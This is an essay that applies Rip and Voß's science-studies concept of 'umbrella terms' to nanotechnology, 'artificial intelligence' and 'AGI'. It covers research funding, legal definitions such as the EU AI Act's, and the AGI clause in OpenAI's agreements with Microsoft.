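# Rip and Voß's concept of umbrella terms applied to "AI", "AGI" and "frontier AI"

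## What Rip and Voß mean by an umbrella term, and how "nanotechnology" became one

An umbrella term is a label that covers varied kinds of research and links them, as a whole, to public concerns and policy. Arie Rip of the University of Twente and Jan-Peter Voß of the Technische Universität Berlin gave the phrase this meaning. Both work in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, fund and govern science and technology. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) develops the concept from two cases, nanotechnology and sustainability research. Neither case concerns artificial intelligence. But "AI", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks) and "frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose models of the moment) also cover very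 different work, and people now use these names when they raise money and write rules.

Rip and Voß call a label an umbrella term only when people use it to bargain between research and a public concern or policy. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which any broad word can be an umbrella term, such as "furniture" for chairs and tables.

### Strategic science

Rip and Voß place umbrella terms at the intersection of two histories. The older is the practice of naming a new field to signal its scientific promise. Chemists did this with "physical chemistry" in the late nineteenth century. In the 1910s and 1920s, the promoters of "colloid science" argued, mostly to other scientists, that their subject deserved support because it was a fourth phase of matter and the key to understanding living things.

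The newer history is the rise of strategic science, in which funders support basic research because they expect it to be useful to society in the long term. In 1984, John Irvine and Ben Martin gave the standard definition of strategic research as basic research carried out in the expectation that it will produce a "broad base of knowledge" likely to help solve "recognised current or future practical problems". Nobody has to name a product, but the funder needs some reason to believe that the research will eventually be used.

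Funding agencies began drawing up strategic programmes in the 1970s, and from the 1980s centres appeared that were supposed to be both excellent and relevant. Competitive project grants partly replaced block funding. Scientists now had to persuade policy makers and other outsiders directly, and a good label helped. Rip and Voß give the example of "the ageing society", a phrase that covers many interrelated problems. Once officials accept it, "ageing research" sounds like a field in its own right, where a specialist might have said "biogerontology". All seven British research councils planned a joint £486 million initiative on ageing and wellbeing.

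### From fragile proposal to fixed term

An umbrella term begins as what Rip and Voß call a "sales proposal", in which scientists package several lines of research together and invite someone to invest in them. The proposal is fragile and may fail, so scientists watch the policy agenda and adjust what they propose, especially the words they use for it.

Policy makers, on the other side, have budgets to justify. They look for productive fields that they can tie to a public interest, and sometimes they start one themselves. Firms, campaign groups and social movements also look for research that bears on their concerns. Rip and Voß describe the two sides as supply and demand, though neither has fixed wants. Scientists learn from funders which problems matter, and funders learn from scientists which problems research might solve. The label acts as a mediator through which scientific promises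 and policy goals shape each other.

At some point the two sides may settle on a shared label. Rip and Voß call this clinching, and they admit that one can recognise it only afterwards. An analyst who knows how the story ended can nearly always find an event to call the clincher, so the concept is more useful for organising past events than for predicting future ones.

After clinching, programmes, strategy meetings, research centres and degree courses follow. Research bodies, funders, agencies, firms and civil groups form what Rip and Voß call an inter-organisational field, which holds together because its members all refer to the same label. The label's promise also gives researchers a protected space in which to pursue their own interests. More people want to join, and they argue over what is inside, outside or peripheral to the field, because whoever can define it can steer its funding.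 In time most users stop noticing these arguments and treat the label as settled, which STS scholars call black-boxing.

The starting point can also be a function that somebody wants performed. Al Gore and others promoted "the information superhighway" in the early 1990s, and government agencies and cities funded projects under that name. Rip and Voß report Kornelia Konrad's finding that when projects failed, the sponsors blamed particular circumstances and invested in further projects rather than reconsidering the promise.

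### The word before the field

Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer, coined "nanotechnology" in 1974 for a kind of very precise machining. Jones (2011), a physicist who took part in the field, describes it in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* as finishing a surface to better than a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray 2005), a historian's account of how American advocates later won federal money for the field, gives a much looser figure, tolerances under a micrometre. Later writers dutifully cite Taniguchi but ignore his definition. Jones adds that chipmakers did achieve nanotechnology in Taniguchi's sense, and that it played little part in the later excitement because its promise had already been fulfilled.

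K. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, brought the term "nanotechnology" into wide use. In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of a protein or smaller that could build almost any object. Drexler's Foresight Institute promoted this programme, known as molecular manufacturing, through meetings and conferences. In 1992 Drexler told a Senate hearing convened by Gore that controlling matter molecule by molecule could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient.

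Most scientists had no use for the word "nanotechnology" and were content, Rip and Voß write, to do materials science or supramolecular chemistry. When Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer received a Nobel Prize in 1986 for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which makes single atoms visible, they placed the work in surface science in their lecture and did not mention nanotechnology. Advocates later added the prize to the history of the field. Switzerland had funding programmes from 1994, and Germany and Sweden from 1996, but these had specific topics. Britain had an even earlier national initiative (Rip and Voß date it to 1986, Jones to 1988), but it failed to interest industry. Although there was a word, a grand vision and some public money by the mid-1990s, Rip and Voß do not yet count "nanotechnology" as an umbrella term, because nobody was using it to tie the research as a whole to a policy.

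### The initiative of 2000

Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), did the most to tie them together. In May 1997 he and two colleagues held a workshop to review nanoscale research. Federal spending that year was $115 million, spread over a dozen agencies. Roco then chaired a working group across those agencies. On 11 March 1999 he took a plan costing about $500 million to two White House officials, Neal Lane and Thomas Kalil, and it beat the competing proposals.

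On the demand side, Lane and Kalil recall running an "active campaign" inside the administration to make nanotechnology a presidential initiative, and discussing with the science agencies the idea of requesting more money than the budget office had advised. On the supply side, Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told a House committee in June 1999 that somebody should "put a flag in the ground" for nanotechnology. He pointed to medical breakthroughs, links between pure science and commerce, and grants for individual researchers. In McCray's account of the hearings, witnesses and officials also worried about Japan and Europe.

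President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The next month, Congress received the National Science and Technology Council's report *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), subtitled "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". Congress approved about $465 million for the first year, 72% more than the year before, and by 2004 annual federal spending was close to a billion dollars.

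For Rip and Voß this was the decisive event. Jones distrusts founding moments and points out that the American programme was not the first, though he grants that it prompted others in Europe and Asia. The two accounts are compatible here, since Rip and Voß also describe years of preparation. They differ more over who was in charge. Jones thinks political and cultural forces largely imposed nanotechnology on scientists. The American record fits Rip and Voß better, because Roco and Smalley, both researchers by training, lobbied hard. Rip and Voß say that scientists in other countries often used the American example to press their governments, with help from a few influential policy makers.

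A funding race followed. Governments compared their spending on nanotechnology and argued that they must not fall behind. The initiative also strengthened an existing trend of research institutes putting the word into their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals devoted to the nanoscale by 1998 and 165 by 2010, of which 142 were still appearing. Times Higher Education's *Top 10 Nanoscience Papers, 2000-09* (2010) gives about 6,500 articles with "nano" in the title for 2000 and some 44,000 for 2009.

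Those counts mix new work with old work under a new name. Schummer and Baird (2004), in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, remark that some fifteen years earlier people would have classed the idea of making new materials at the nanometre scale as synthetic chemistry or materials science. Jones lists the older fields that came under the nanotechnology label, among them semiconductor physics, molecular electronics, surface science, the chemistry of carbon clusters and colloid science, whose name had itself once been an umbrella term.

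Jones also explains why people in such different fields might want to share a name. Some promised a lot but had little to sell, and they gained credibility by sharing a label with those who already had products. The latter, such as the makers of fine powders for sunscreen, did unglamorous work that the label made more exciting. The scope of the term also changed. The official American definition covers work at 1 to 100 nanometres, but Grieneisen and Zhang (2011), in *Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, found that the consensus definition had come to include many structures with no dimension that small.

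### Drexler's exclusion and the bill for the promise

Once the label brought money, it mattered who could speak for it. Mainstream researchers began to call molecular manufacturing science fiction. In December 2003 the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between Drexler and Smalley on whether it was feasible, which came to represent the split. Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that the magazine's editors helped create the split by reducing a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed camps. Drexler tried to reclaim the word by calling the mainstream work superficial and his own "deep" nanotechnology, but Rip and Voß write that he "lost the struggle".

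It is less clear whether he lost on the science. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal sympathetic to Drexler, maintained that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him and that politicians still believed they were paying for his vision. The second claim has some support. McCray notes that when Lane praised nanoscale research to Congress in 1998, he spoke of manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea from Drexler's writings. Officials kept much of the promise Drexler had made famous but dropped him. Drexler's explanation was that the initiative's leaders feared public alarm would threaten their funding. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had raised such an alarm in *Wired* in April 2000, warning that self-replicating machines might destroy whole ecosystems. McCray found no direct evidence that the article affected the debate in Congress that summer.

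In the first years, funders gave money somewhat indiscriminately, and researchers could follow their interests. Nanotechnology produced coatings, dirt-repellent textiles and stronger tennis racquets, but big innovations were slow to come, and venture capitalists began to withdraw. By the late 2000s policy makers wanted value for money, and the label that had sheltered researchers gave their sponsors a way to make demands on them. Rip and Voß illustrate the change with two Dutch consortia. NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, could present its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its publicly funded successor, NanoNextNL, had to frame much of its work around energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of the budget on research related to possible risks.

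The single name also causes trouble when people treat "nanotechnology" as one thing, because a worry about one nanomaterial easily becomes a worry about all of them, and regulators face a question that has no general answer. The European Commission started to write "nanosciences and nanotechnologies", and Rip and Voß read the plural as both a response to this lumping together and a recognition of variety. Thoreau (2010), in *Confronter l'incertain*, describes the same gradual move from singular to plural in research and public debate.

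### Sustainability research, where no label won

Sustainability research started from a problem, whereas nanotechnology started from a technical opportunity. In 1987 a United Nations commission made "sustainable development" a political goal, and scientists then competed under rival names to supply the knowledge for it. "Global change research" and "earth system science" had backers in large international programmes. The researchers who launched "sustainability science" in the journal *Science* in 2001 made the boldest claim, that the subject needed new concepts and methods. Their term gained a journal in 2006 and a section in the proceedings of the US National Academy of Sciences in 2008, but it did not displace the others.

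Rip and Voß do not count the word "sustainability" by itself as an umbrella term, because it is not a fixed name for any bundle of research. It is an example of what Bos, Walhout and colleagues call "big words" in *Steering with big words*, meaning undisputed concepts that everyone can interpret differently.

One reason for the stalemate is funding. A government can fund nanotechnology to get ahead of its neighbours, but sustainability is a global good, so national funders have to act together. In 2012 funders and scientific councils launched a joint ten-year programme called "Future Earth: research for global sustainability", a name that combined several of the candidate labels. Rip and Voß saw a field forming there while the argument over its name went on. They treat the two cases as the same process at different phases. This assumes that a dominant term will eventually emerge, which was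 a guess in 2013.

### How a label governs

Rip and Voß call an established umbrella term a technology of de facto governance, meaning steering that results from what people do rather than from a formal rule or plan. They identify two ways it works.

The label is an arena where people who want resources have to argue about what it covers and who may use it. The outcome determines who gets money and standing. Drexler's defeat is the clearest example.

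The label also has effects after people stop arguing about it, because later users no longer see the decisions behind it. A ministry that sets up a "nanotechnology" programme adopts earlier decisions about what counts as nanotechnology, usually without knowing that anyone made them. By then, Rip and Voß say, people who avoid the term put themselves at a disadvantage. For example, a chemist who thinks the word is meaningless may still have to use it in a grant application.

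Rip and Voß ask whether umbrella terms are mere fashion, and answer that the label may well disappear but the organisations and working relationships that grew up around it will last. For nanotechnology, they expected the journals, institutes and habits of interdisciplinary work to survive the hype. Their evidence for this was thin in 2013, when the label was still in use and 23 of the 165 journals had already closed. Still, they made a definite prediction that the term would have lasting effects, which someone who thought it hollow would not make.

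The word "empty" comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who wrote of "empty signifiers". Joscha Wullweber applied the idea to nanotechnology in a 2008 article, which Rip and Voß cite in a footnote as making a similar point about struggles over definition and resources. Coenen and Fautz (2011), in *Analysing the Janus Face of Nanotechnology*, summarise the fuller argument of Wullweber's later book. He argues that American policy makers emptied "nanotechnology" of the particular meaning Drexler gave it and could then attach it to goals almost everyone shares, such as wealth and clean production, so that only the signifier holds the whole project together.

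The project is still real, and Wullweber took it seriously enough to oppose it. In *Nanotechnologie*, a short article for German readers, Wullweber urges critics to attack the innovation project as a whole, since otherwise they will end up debating how to carry it out and never whether to. Wullweber differs from Rip and Voß in emphasis, but the difference affects what one expects to happen next. If the word alone holds the project together, the project should break up when the word loses its force. Rip and Voß think that laboratories, careers and funding lines also come to hold it together.

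Scholars who study a label also help keep it going. Social research on nanotechnology grew with the field. According to *The larger world of nano* in Physics Today, about 4% of the American initiative's money was for ethical, legal and social studies, together with education and outreach. Rip and Voß received funding for projects in both of the fields they describe, and say that they sometimes intervened in them, "albeit modestly". They accept that studying an umbrella term strengthens it, even when the study deconstructs it, and that people in the field could use their paper in the next struggle. They disagree with the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that analysts should let the people they study define and order the social world. Rip and Voß write that talking about "nanotechnology" or "sustainability science" at all "helps make them become more real", and they see no way for a scholar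 to avoid this.

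## "Artificial intelligence" as a label for research, funding and law

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It suggested that ten men spend two months of the following summer on the project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth, wrote it with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

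"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) listed seven topics: programming computers to do what other machines do, getting them to use language, networks of artificial neurons, measuring how much work a calculation takes, self-improvement, forming abstractions, and the role of randomness in creative thought. Some of these were branches of mathematics, and others were closer to psychology or the study of the brain. The proposal joined them under the conjecture that any feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

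McCarthy had already approached the Rockefeller Foundation for the money in early 1955. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, the foundation's director of biological and medical research was unsure that it would pay for something so visionary. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026), a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, calls the name a marketing term from its first use. In her account, the proposers needed a name that would cover diverse problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication in animals and machines. McCarthy later gave a more personal reason for keeping his distance from cybernetics, saying that he did not want to have Wiener as a guru or to argue with him.

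Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to the workshop with a working program, preferred to call their research "complex information processing". That phrase describes what the programs did, while "artificial intelligence" describes what their makers hoped to achieve. The more ambitious name became standard, as one would expect from Rip and Voß's account, but this does not prove that it did so because funders liked it.

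The Dartmouth document is a sales proposal in Rip and Voß's sense, but the rest of their account fits 1955 less well. Strategic science had not yet begun, and the proposers, like the promoters of "colloid science", offered a scientific advance without mentioning industry, health or any national need. "Artificial intelligence" was not yet an umbrella term, because nobody was using it to link the research to public policy.

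### Promises and state funding in Germany

That link came later, and the German case shows how. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, follows the field in Germany from the 1970s, using policy documents and 19 interviews with experts. He treats AI as a "promising technology", a concept taken partly from a 1998 essay by Harro van Lente and Arie Rip. On this view, developers make a general promise that attracts other people, and together they build a new field as they try to fulfil it. Hirsch-Kreinsen does not cite Rip and Voß's 2013 paper, and he writes more about promises than about names, so reading his history as that of an umbrella term goes beyond his own argument.

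About 30 scientists held the first organised German meeting on "Künstliche Intelligenz" in Bonn in February 1975. *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2023) describes three groups with separate interests: proving theorems by machine, processing language, and recognising images. They worked in a niche within computer science, which the federal government was already funding.

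In the early 1980s AI's promise became commercial. Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist, told the German Informatics Society in 1980 that expert systems (programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists) would have great economic importance, citing uses in medicine, chemistry and mineral prospecting. Two years later Japan launched its Fifth Generation programme, which was supposed to let people talk to computers in ordinary language within ten years. The German government responded with an information technology programme that concentrated on AI and related subjects. The European Commission started ESPRIT, which covered information technology in general and had 750 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) for five years from 1984. The University of Kaiserslautern appointed Germany's first professor of AI in 1983. In 1988 the German research ministry prompted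 the founding of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in partnership with large companies.

Expert systems then disappointed nearly everyone because they were complicated, expensive to introduce and rarely profitable. Companies cut their AI research, the number of firms holding shares in DFKI fell during the 1990s, and the ministries became sceptical. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA moved its money to other projects at about the same time.

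The organisations survived, as Rip and Voß's account would predict. Jörg Siekmann, a leading researcher, wrote in 1994 that the boom had left behind a research structure without equal in Europe. Over the following years German researchers returned to neural networks, which American critics had rejected in the 1960s. This looks like an example of a protected space, since institutes that had grown on the promise of expert systems could turn to a different approach after it failed. The label also survived in the names of institutes and working groups, and was available when the technology improved.

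By the 2010s AI was attracting policy makers again. In 2017 a forum of more than 60 people from universities, companies, consultancies and federal ministries recommended public support for AI and presented its report to the Chancellor at a trade fair. The coalition agreement of early 2018 took up the recommendations, and the government published a national AI strategy at the end of that year that called AI a "key enabling technology". A senior ministry official told Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski that politicians saw AI as a "lighthouse" project that would make them look forward-thinking. Ministry staff had sat on the forum that advised the ministries, so supply and demand were hardly separate.

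Hirsch-Kreinsen gives no spending figures, so the link between promises and funding rests on the order of events and insiders' recollections. The order is fairly convincing, but it creates a difficulty for the idea of clinching. In 1988 an observer could have named the founding of DFKI as the moment when scientists and funders settled on "AI". A few years later that agreement had broken down, and 2018 now looks like the better candidate. The "AI" label lost its backers and won them back, which has no parallel in the nanotechnology case. Bender adds that during such "AI winters" people kept working on translation or image processing under those narrower names, which suggests that researchers use the broad label only when it benefits them.

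### What researchers and policy documents mean by it

A ministry can fund AI without deciding exactly what it is, but a regulator has to know which systems a rule applies to, so the term's different meanings begin to matter in regulation. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compares researchers' definitions with those in policy documents, using a scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The scheme separates definitions that compare machines with people from those that compare them with an ideal, such as reaching a given goal as well as possible.

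In a 2019 survey, 98 AI researchers were asked whether six devices were based on AI. The share who said yes was 93% for Apple's voice assistant Siri, 80% for automated licence plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photographs, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, 11% for an infrared camera and zero for binoculars. Researchers can therefore agree quite well on examples even without an agreed definition. Only 18 of them wrote a definition, and 72% of those definitions were ideal-type. In a second survey, of 86 researchers, 65% chose an ideal-type definition as the best of four.

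The 40 policy documents were published between 2017 and 2019. Of the definitions in them, 57% compared machines with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers'. Fifteen documents contained recommendations about AI but no definition of it.

Eighteen definitions is a small sample, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56% of them. The second survey is better evidence. "Policy makers" is also a loose label for the other group, because companies such as Microsoft and campaigning research institutes wrote some of the documents. Still, the pattern fits what Rip and Voß say about mediators. Comparisons with people connect AI to public hopes and fears, while technical definitions suit the people who build it. Because both groups use the same word, they can think they are discussing the same thing.

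Krafft and colleagues regard this as a danger because officials who picture humanlike machines may overlook the software they already use. An earlier study by three of the same authors found that city employees did not consider licence plate readers or booking-photo software to be AI, though most researchers do.

### From definition to legal scope

As a remedy, Krafft and colleagues recommended the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". They liked it because it includes systems already in use and makes clear that people set the goals.

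The OECD has since changed the wording. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, quotes a version that describes a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" and whose objectives may be "explicit or implicit". This version adds "content" to the list of outputs, so it covers programs that write text or make pictures. It also drops the phrase "human-defined", which Krafft and colleagues had praised.

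The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act combined a general definition with a list of specific techniques, which officials were to keep up to date. Dahlke's example of linear regression shows why a list might be useful. Regression, the routine statistical method of fitting a line to data, takes in information, minimises an error and improves with more data, so it formally satisfies many definitions of AI. Dahlke would exclude it because it does not form new concepts, but admits that the boundary is less clear for slightly more sophisticated methods. The Act as adopted in 2024 dropped the list and used wording close to the OECD's newer version. Its definition relies heavily on the verb "infers" to separate AI from ordinary software.

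Using the label in law also changes what people want from it. "Nanotechnology" mainly brought money to those who used the term, but in a law such as the AI Act, "AI" also carries duties. A company may find it useful to describe a product as AI to investors and as plain statistics to a regulator. People still dispute what the label covers, but some of them now want to be excluded from it.

### Whether to keep the word

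Dahlke proposes keeping the term "AI" but defining it more clearly, in order to "increase its potency as a mediator". Others would rather stop using it, such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who has argued that there is no AI. Dahlke replies that language is collective and the word is too popular to abandon. Citing Rip and Voß, he adds that umbrella terms mediate between science and society and let social scientists study large developments together, such as the effect of AI on the whole economy. His definition combines a technical part (systems that process inputs, infer concepts and generate outputs with varying autonomy) with a human purpose (to automate labour or augment intelligence).

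The step from mediation to clarity is doubtful, because nothing in Rip and Voß's account implies that a label mediates better when its meaning is more exact. Their main case suggests otherwise, since "nanotechnology" flourished while researchers applied it to structures outside the official size range. *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024) locates the core of AI's promise in the term's ambiguity and calls "AI" a "very loose umbrella term", a phrase borrowed from Frederike Kaltheuner. The paper uses "umbrella" in the ordinary sense and does not cite Rip and Voß, but if it is right, a precise definition would make the label less attractive to some of the people it now brings together. Dahlke's case is stronger for research and law, where people need to know what they are counting or regulating.

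In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that a stable idea of AI as a thing enables further investment in the techniques associated with it. Controversies about AI strengthen the idea, she argues, because they take AI's existence for granted. Rip and Voß saw no way for scholars to avoid this effect, but Suchman asks critics to unsettle the category and to look at particular techniques, where they are used and what they do.

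Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, go further and describe the search for a definition as a decoy. They say that while scholars and officials argue about what AI is, investors and companies go on accumulating money and power, helped by the vagueness of the word. Their example is funding in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. To obtain money, entrepreneurs, academics and civil society groups had to present their work as advancing or criticising AI, and funders who feared being left behind changed their priorities. The paper gives no figures for this, but the pattern closely resembles what happened when institutes put "nano" into their names. It also supports Suchman's point that criticism can reinforce the label, since critics were among those applying for funding.

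Suchman objects that AI has become too solid a category, while Vertesi and colleagues object that it stays too fluid. They can both be right, because people can treat AI as a single thing that is arriving and needs investment without settling which thing it is.

However, the decoy claim is too broad as an argument against defining AI. A better definition would determine whether a city has to report its licence plate readers, even though it might not redirect a single investment. Vertesi and colleagues also count regulation among the decoys, but people affected by a system need some rule they can invoke, and a rule must have a scope. They also need a collective name themselves. They call the network of firms, financiers and infrastructure "the Project of AI", a label that covers many different activities.

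Bender objects that the label "AI" groups separate systems together and so suggests a single technology that can learn anything. Her examples include programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match faces, and generate text or images. The grouping also helps salespeople, because customers impressed by a fluent chatbot find unrelated products labelled AI more credible. Jones noticed the same transfer of credibility in nanotechnology.

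Bender cites estimates that worldwide investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024 and that AI companies received 64% of the funding for American start-ups in the first half of 2025. These figures have the same weakness as the counts of "nano" articles, since both depend on what people choose to include under the label.

### When one model does many of the tasks

Bender's argument relies on the claim that the systems "are all purpose-built". That was a fair description for most of the field's history, but it is now only partly true. By 2026, a single general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could translate, transcribe speech, describe a photograph, write software and answer questions about law or chemistry. Several items on Bender's list have therefore become functions of one model, and someone who uses "AI" to mean such models is referring to something fairly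 definite.

Bender accepts that engineers can train the same algorithm separately for different tasks, but she thinks researchers have wrongly claimed that systems learn as flexibly as people do. General-purpose models fall between these descriptions, because the same trained model handles many tasks, whether or not it learns as a person does. She also maintains that language models only manipulate the form of language and that test results do not show that they reason. Even if she were right, this would not answer the objection. Whether the same model can perform different tasks, such as translating a contract, bears on whether the name covers unrelated technologies, but whether the model understands the contract does not.

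The German experts interviewed in 2021 and 2022 did not expect this development either. Many thought it was a mistake to equate AI with machine learning, and Hirsch-Kreinsen concluded that the field would diversify into well-defined applications and combine learning with hand-written rules. The most prominent systems have since become more general instead.

The label has thus gained a technical core, but it also covers much outside that core. Protein structure prediction, product recommendation, face matching and licence plate reading still rely largely on specialised systems. Public discussion of AI has narrowed towards chatbots, while the legal definitions have stayed broad. The EU's AI Act has rules for AI systems and additional rules for general-purpose models. The mismatch between public discussion and legal definitions could mislead people in a new way. A legislator who has used a chatbot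 may assume that a program for ranking job applicants works similarly, when it may be a simple statistical model with different faults.

Even when AI systems share the same core technology, their uses also vary. A hospital may use a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records and a school may use the same model to mark essays, but the errors to look for, the people harmed and the authorities responsible differ.

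## "Artificial general intelligence" as a research goal and a corporate promise

By the 1990s "artificial intelligence" covered so much specialised software that people who hoped to build a machine with the full range of human mental abilities needed another name for their goal, which they came to call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Because AGI is a goal, companies can promise it and investors can fund it before anyone agrees that it exists. Critics of AGI have mostly used concepts related to Rip and Voß's, such as hype and "imaginaries", and have not discussed AGI as an umbrella term.

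### A warning about war

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, made the earliest well-known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the 1997 conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute. He feared an arms race. If assemblers could copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, a country that started building weapons slightly late might never catch up.

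Gubrud argued that AI could cause the same arms race without any nanotechnology. People limit how fast a country can arm, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems, conscious or not, that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud wanted arms control and eventually a single international security system. He was not asking anyone to fund AGI, so the paper is not a sales proposal in Rip and Voß's sense.

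By the usual account, based on the recollections of those involved, Shane Legg suggested the phrase to his fellow AI researcher Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s as a book title, apparently without knowing of Gubrud's paper. They wanted to distinguish their aim from the narrow programs most AI researchers were then writing. The term still circulated among enthusiasts for molecular manufacturing. In a 2005 item on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the writers call themselves experts on advanced nanotechnology but "not experts on AGI". In 2007, the Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology printed an article by Goertzel on the role of AGI in "cybernetic immortality" next to one on uploading minds to computers.

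Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and in 2018 OpenAI made AGI part of its stated mission. In about a decade, the term had spread from the margins of research to well-funded laboratories.

### Paid work or mental ability

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Under the charter's definition, whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on the economy, because the work that people will pay for changes over time.

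Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI once it does at least as well as an educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities, without reference to the economy. They measure this with tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give to people. The tasks cover ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results. Each ability, such as mathematics, visual processing or storing new long-term memories, counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

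GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing memories. These scores are too old to show how close the best systems of late 2026 are to AGI.

Suppose a later system gets full marks for nine abilities but still zero for memory. Its score is 90%, so it is not AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. But a company could keep the system's notes in a database and feed them back to it whenever it starts work. If the system then outperformed people at most paid work with little supervision, it would be AGI by OpenAI's charter. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this kind of mismatch and write that their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

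Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, prefers their scheme to narrower tests but objects to its equal weights. A system that cannot retain anything new loses only ten points, though Reynolds doubts that it is generally intelligent. The objection affects any claim that a system is 57% or 90% of the way to AGI, but not the threshold itself, because only a perfect score counts as AGI.

### The agreement with Microsoft

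OpenAI also used the term in its dealings with Microsoft, which first invested in 2019. OpenAI said then that it needed a lot of capital for computing, and that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" because building a product to pay for the computing would mean changing its focus. Under a clause in the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) collects the companies' later statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

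The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to decide when the company had achieved it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A very capable system might fail this financial test because competitors had forced prices down.

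OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried that OpenAI might declare it prematurely. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. The revenue-sharing agreement would end when the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

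Under the latest known terms, from 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. According to OpenAI (2026), its own payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison and The Decoder, a news site, both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The announcement does not mention AGI, so this is an inference. It is sound for the licence and the payments, which now have fixed end dates. But the announcement also does not mention the expert panel or the research methods, so the term "AGI" may still appear somewhere in the contract.

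### Who pays for the promise

In the nanotechnology case, scientists offered research and public agencies paid for it. With AGI, companies make the offer and private investors provide most of the money, but the two sides are harder to separate. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and could pursue AGI by itself. Microsoft is also a supplier to OpenAI, which agreed in 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including shared revenue.

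Private funders may tolerate a grander and vaguer promise than public ones, because a ministry that pays for research has to show voters some benefit, while an investor can profit as soon as other investors value the company more highly, even if AGI never arrives.

This raises doubt about whether "AGI" is an umbrella term. Rip and Voß's condition was a link to public concerns or policy. OpenAI's stated mission is for AGI to benefit "all of humanity", but the licence is an agreement between two companies and lacks such a link.

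The clearer link between "AGI" and policy is fear of the technology. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a group that warns of a catastrophe caused by AGI and calls for global containment and for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much like Gubrud, this group uses "AGI" to name something that governments need to control. The term therefore meets Rip and Voß's condition in debates about risk, but hardly in the deals that fund the research.

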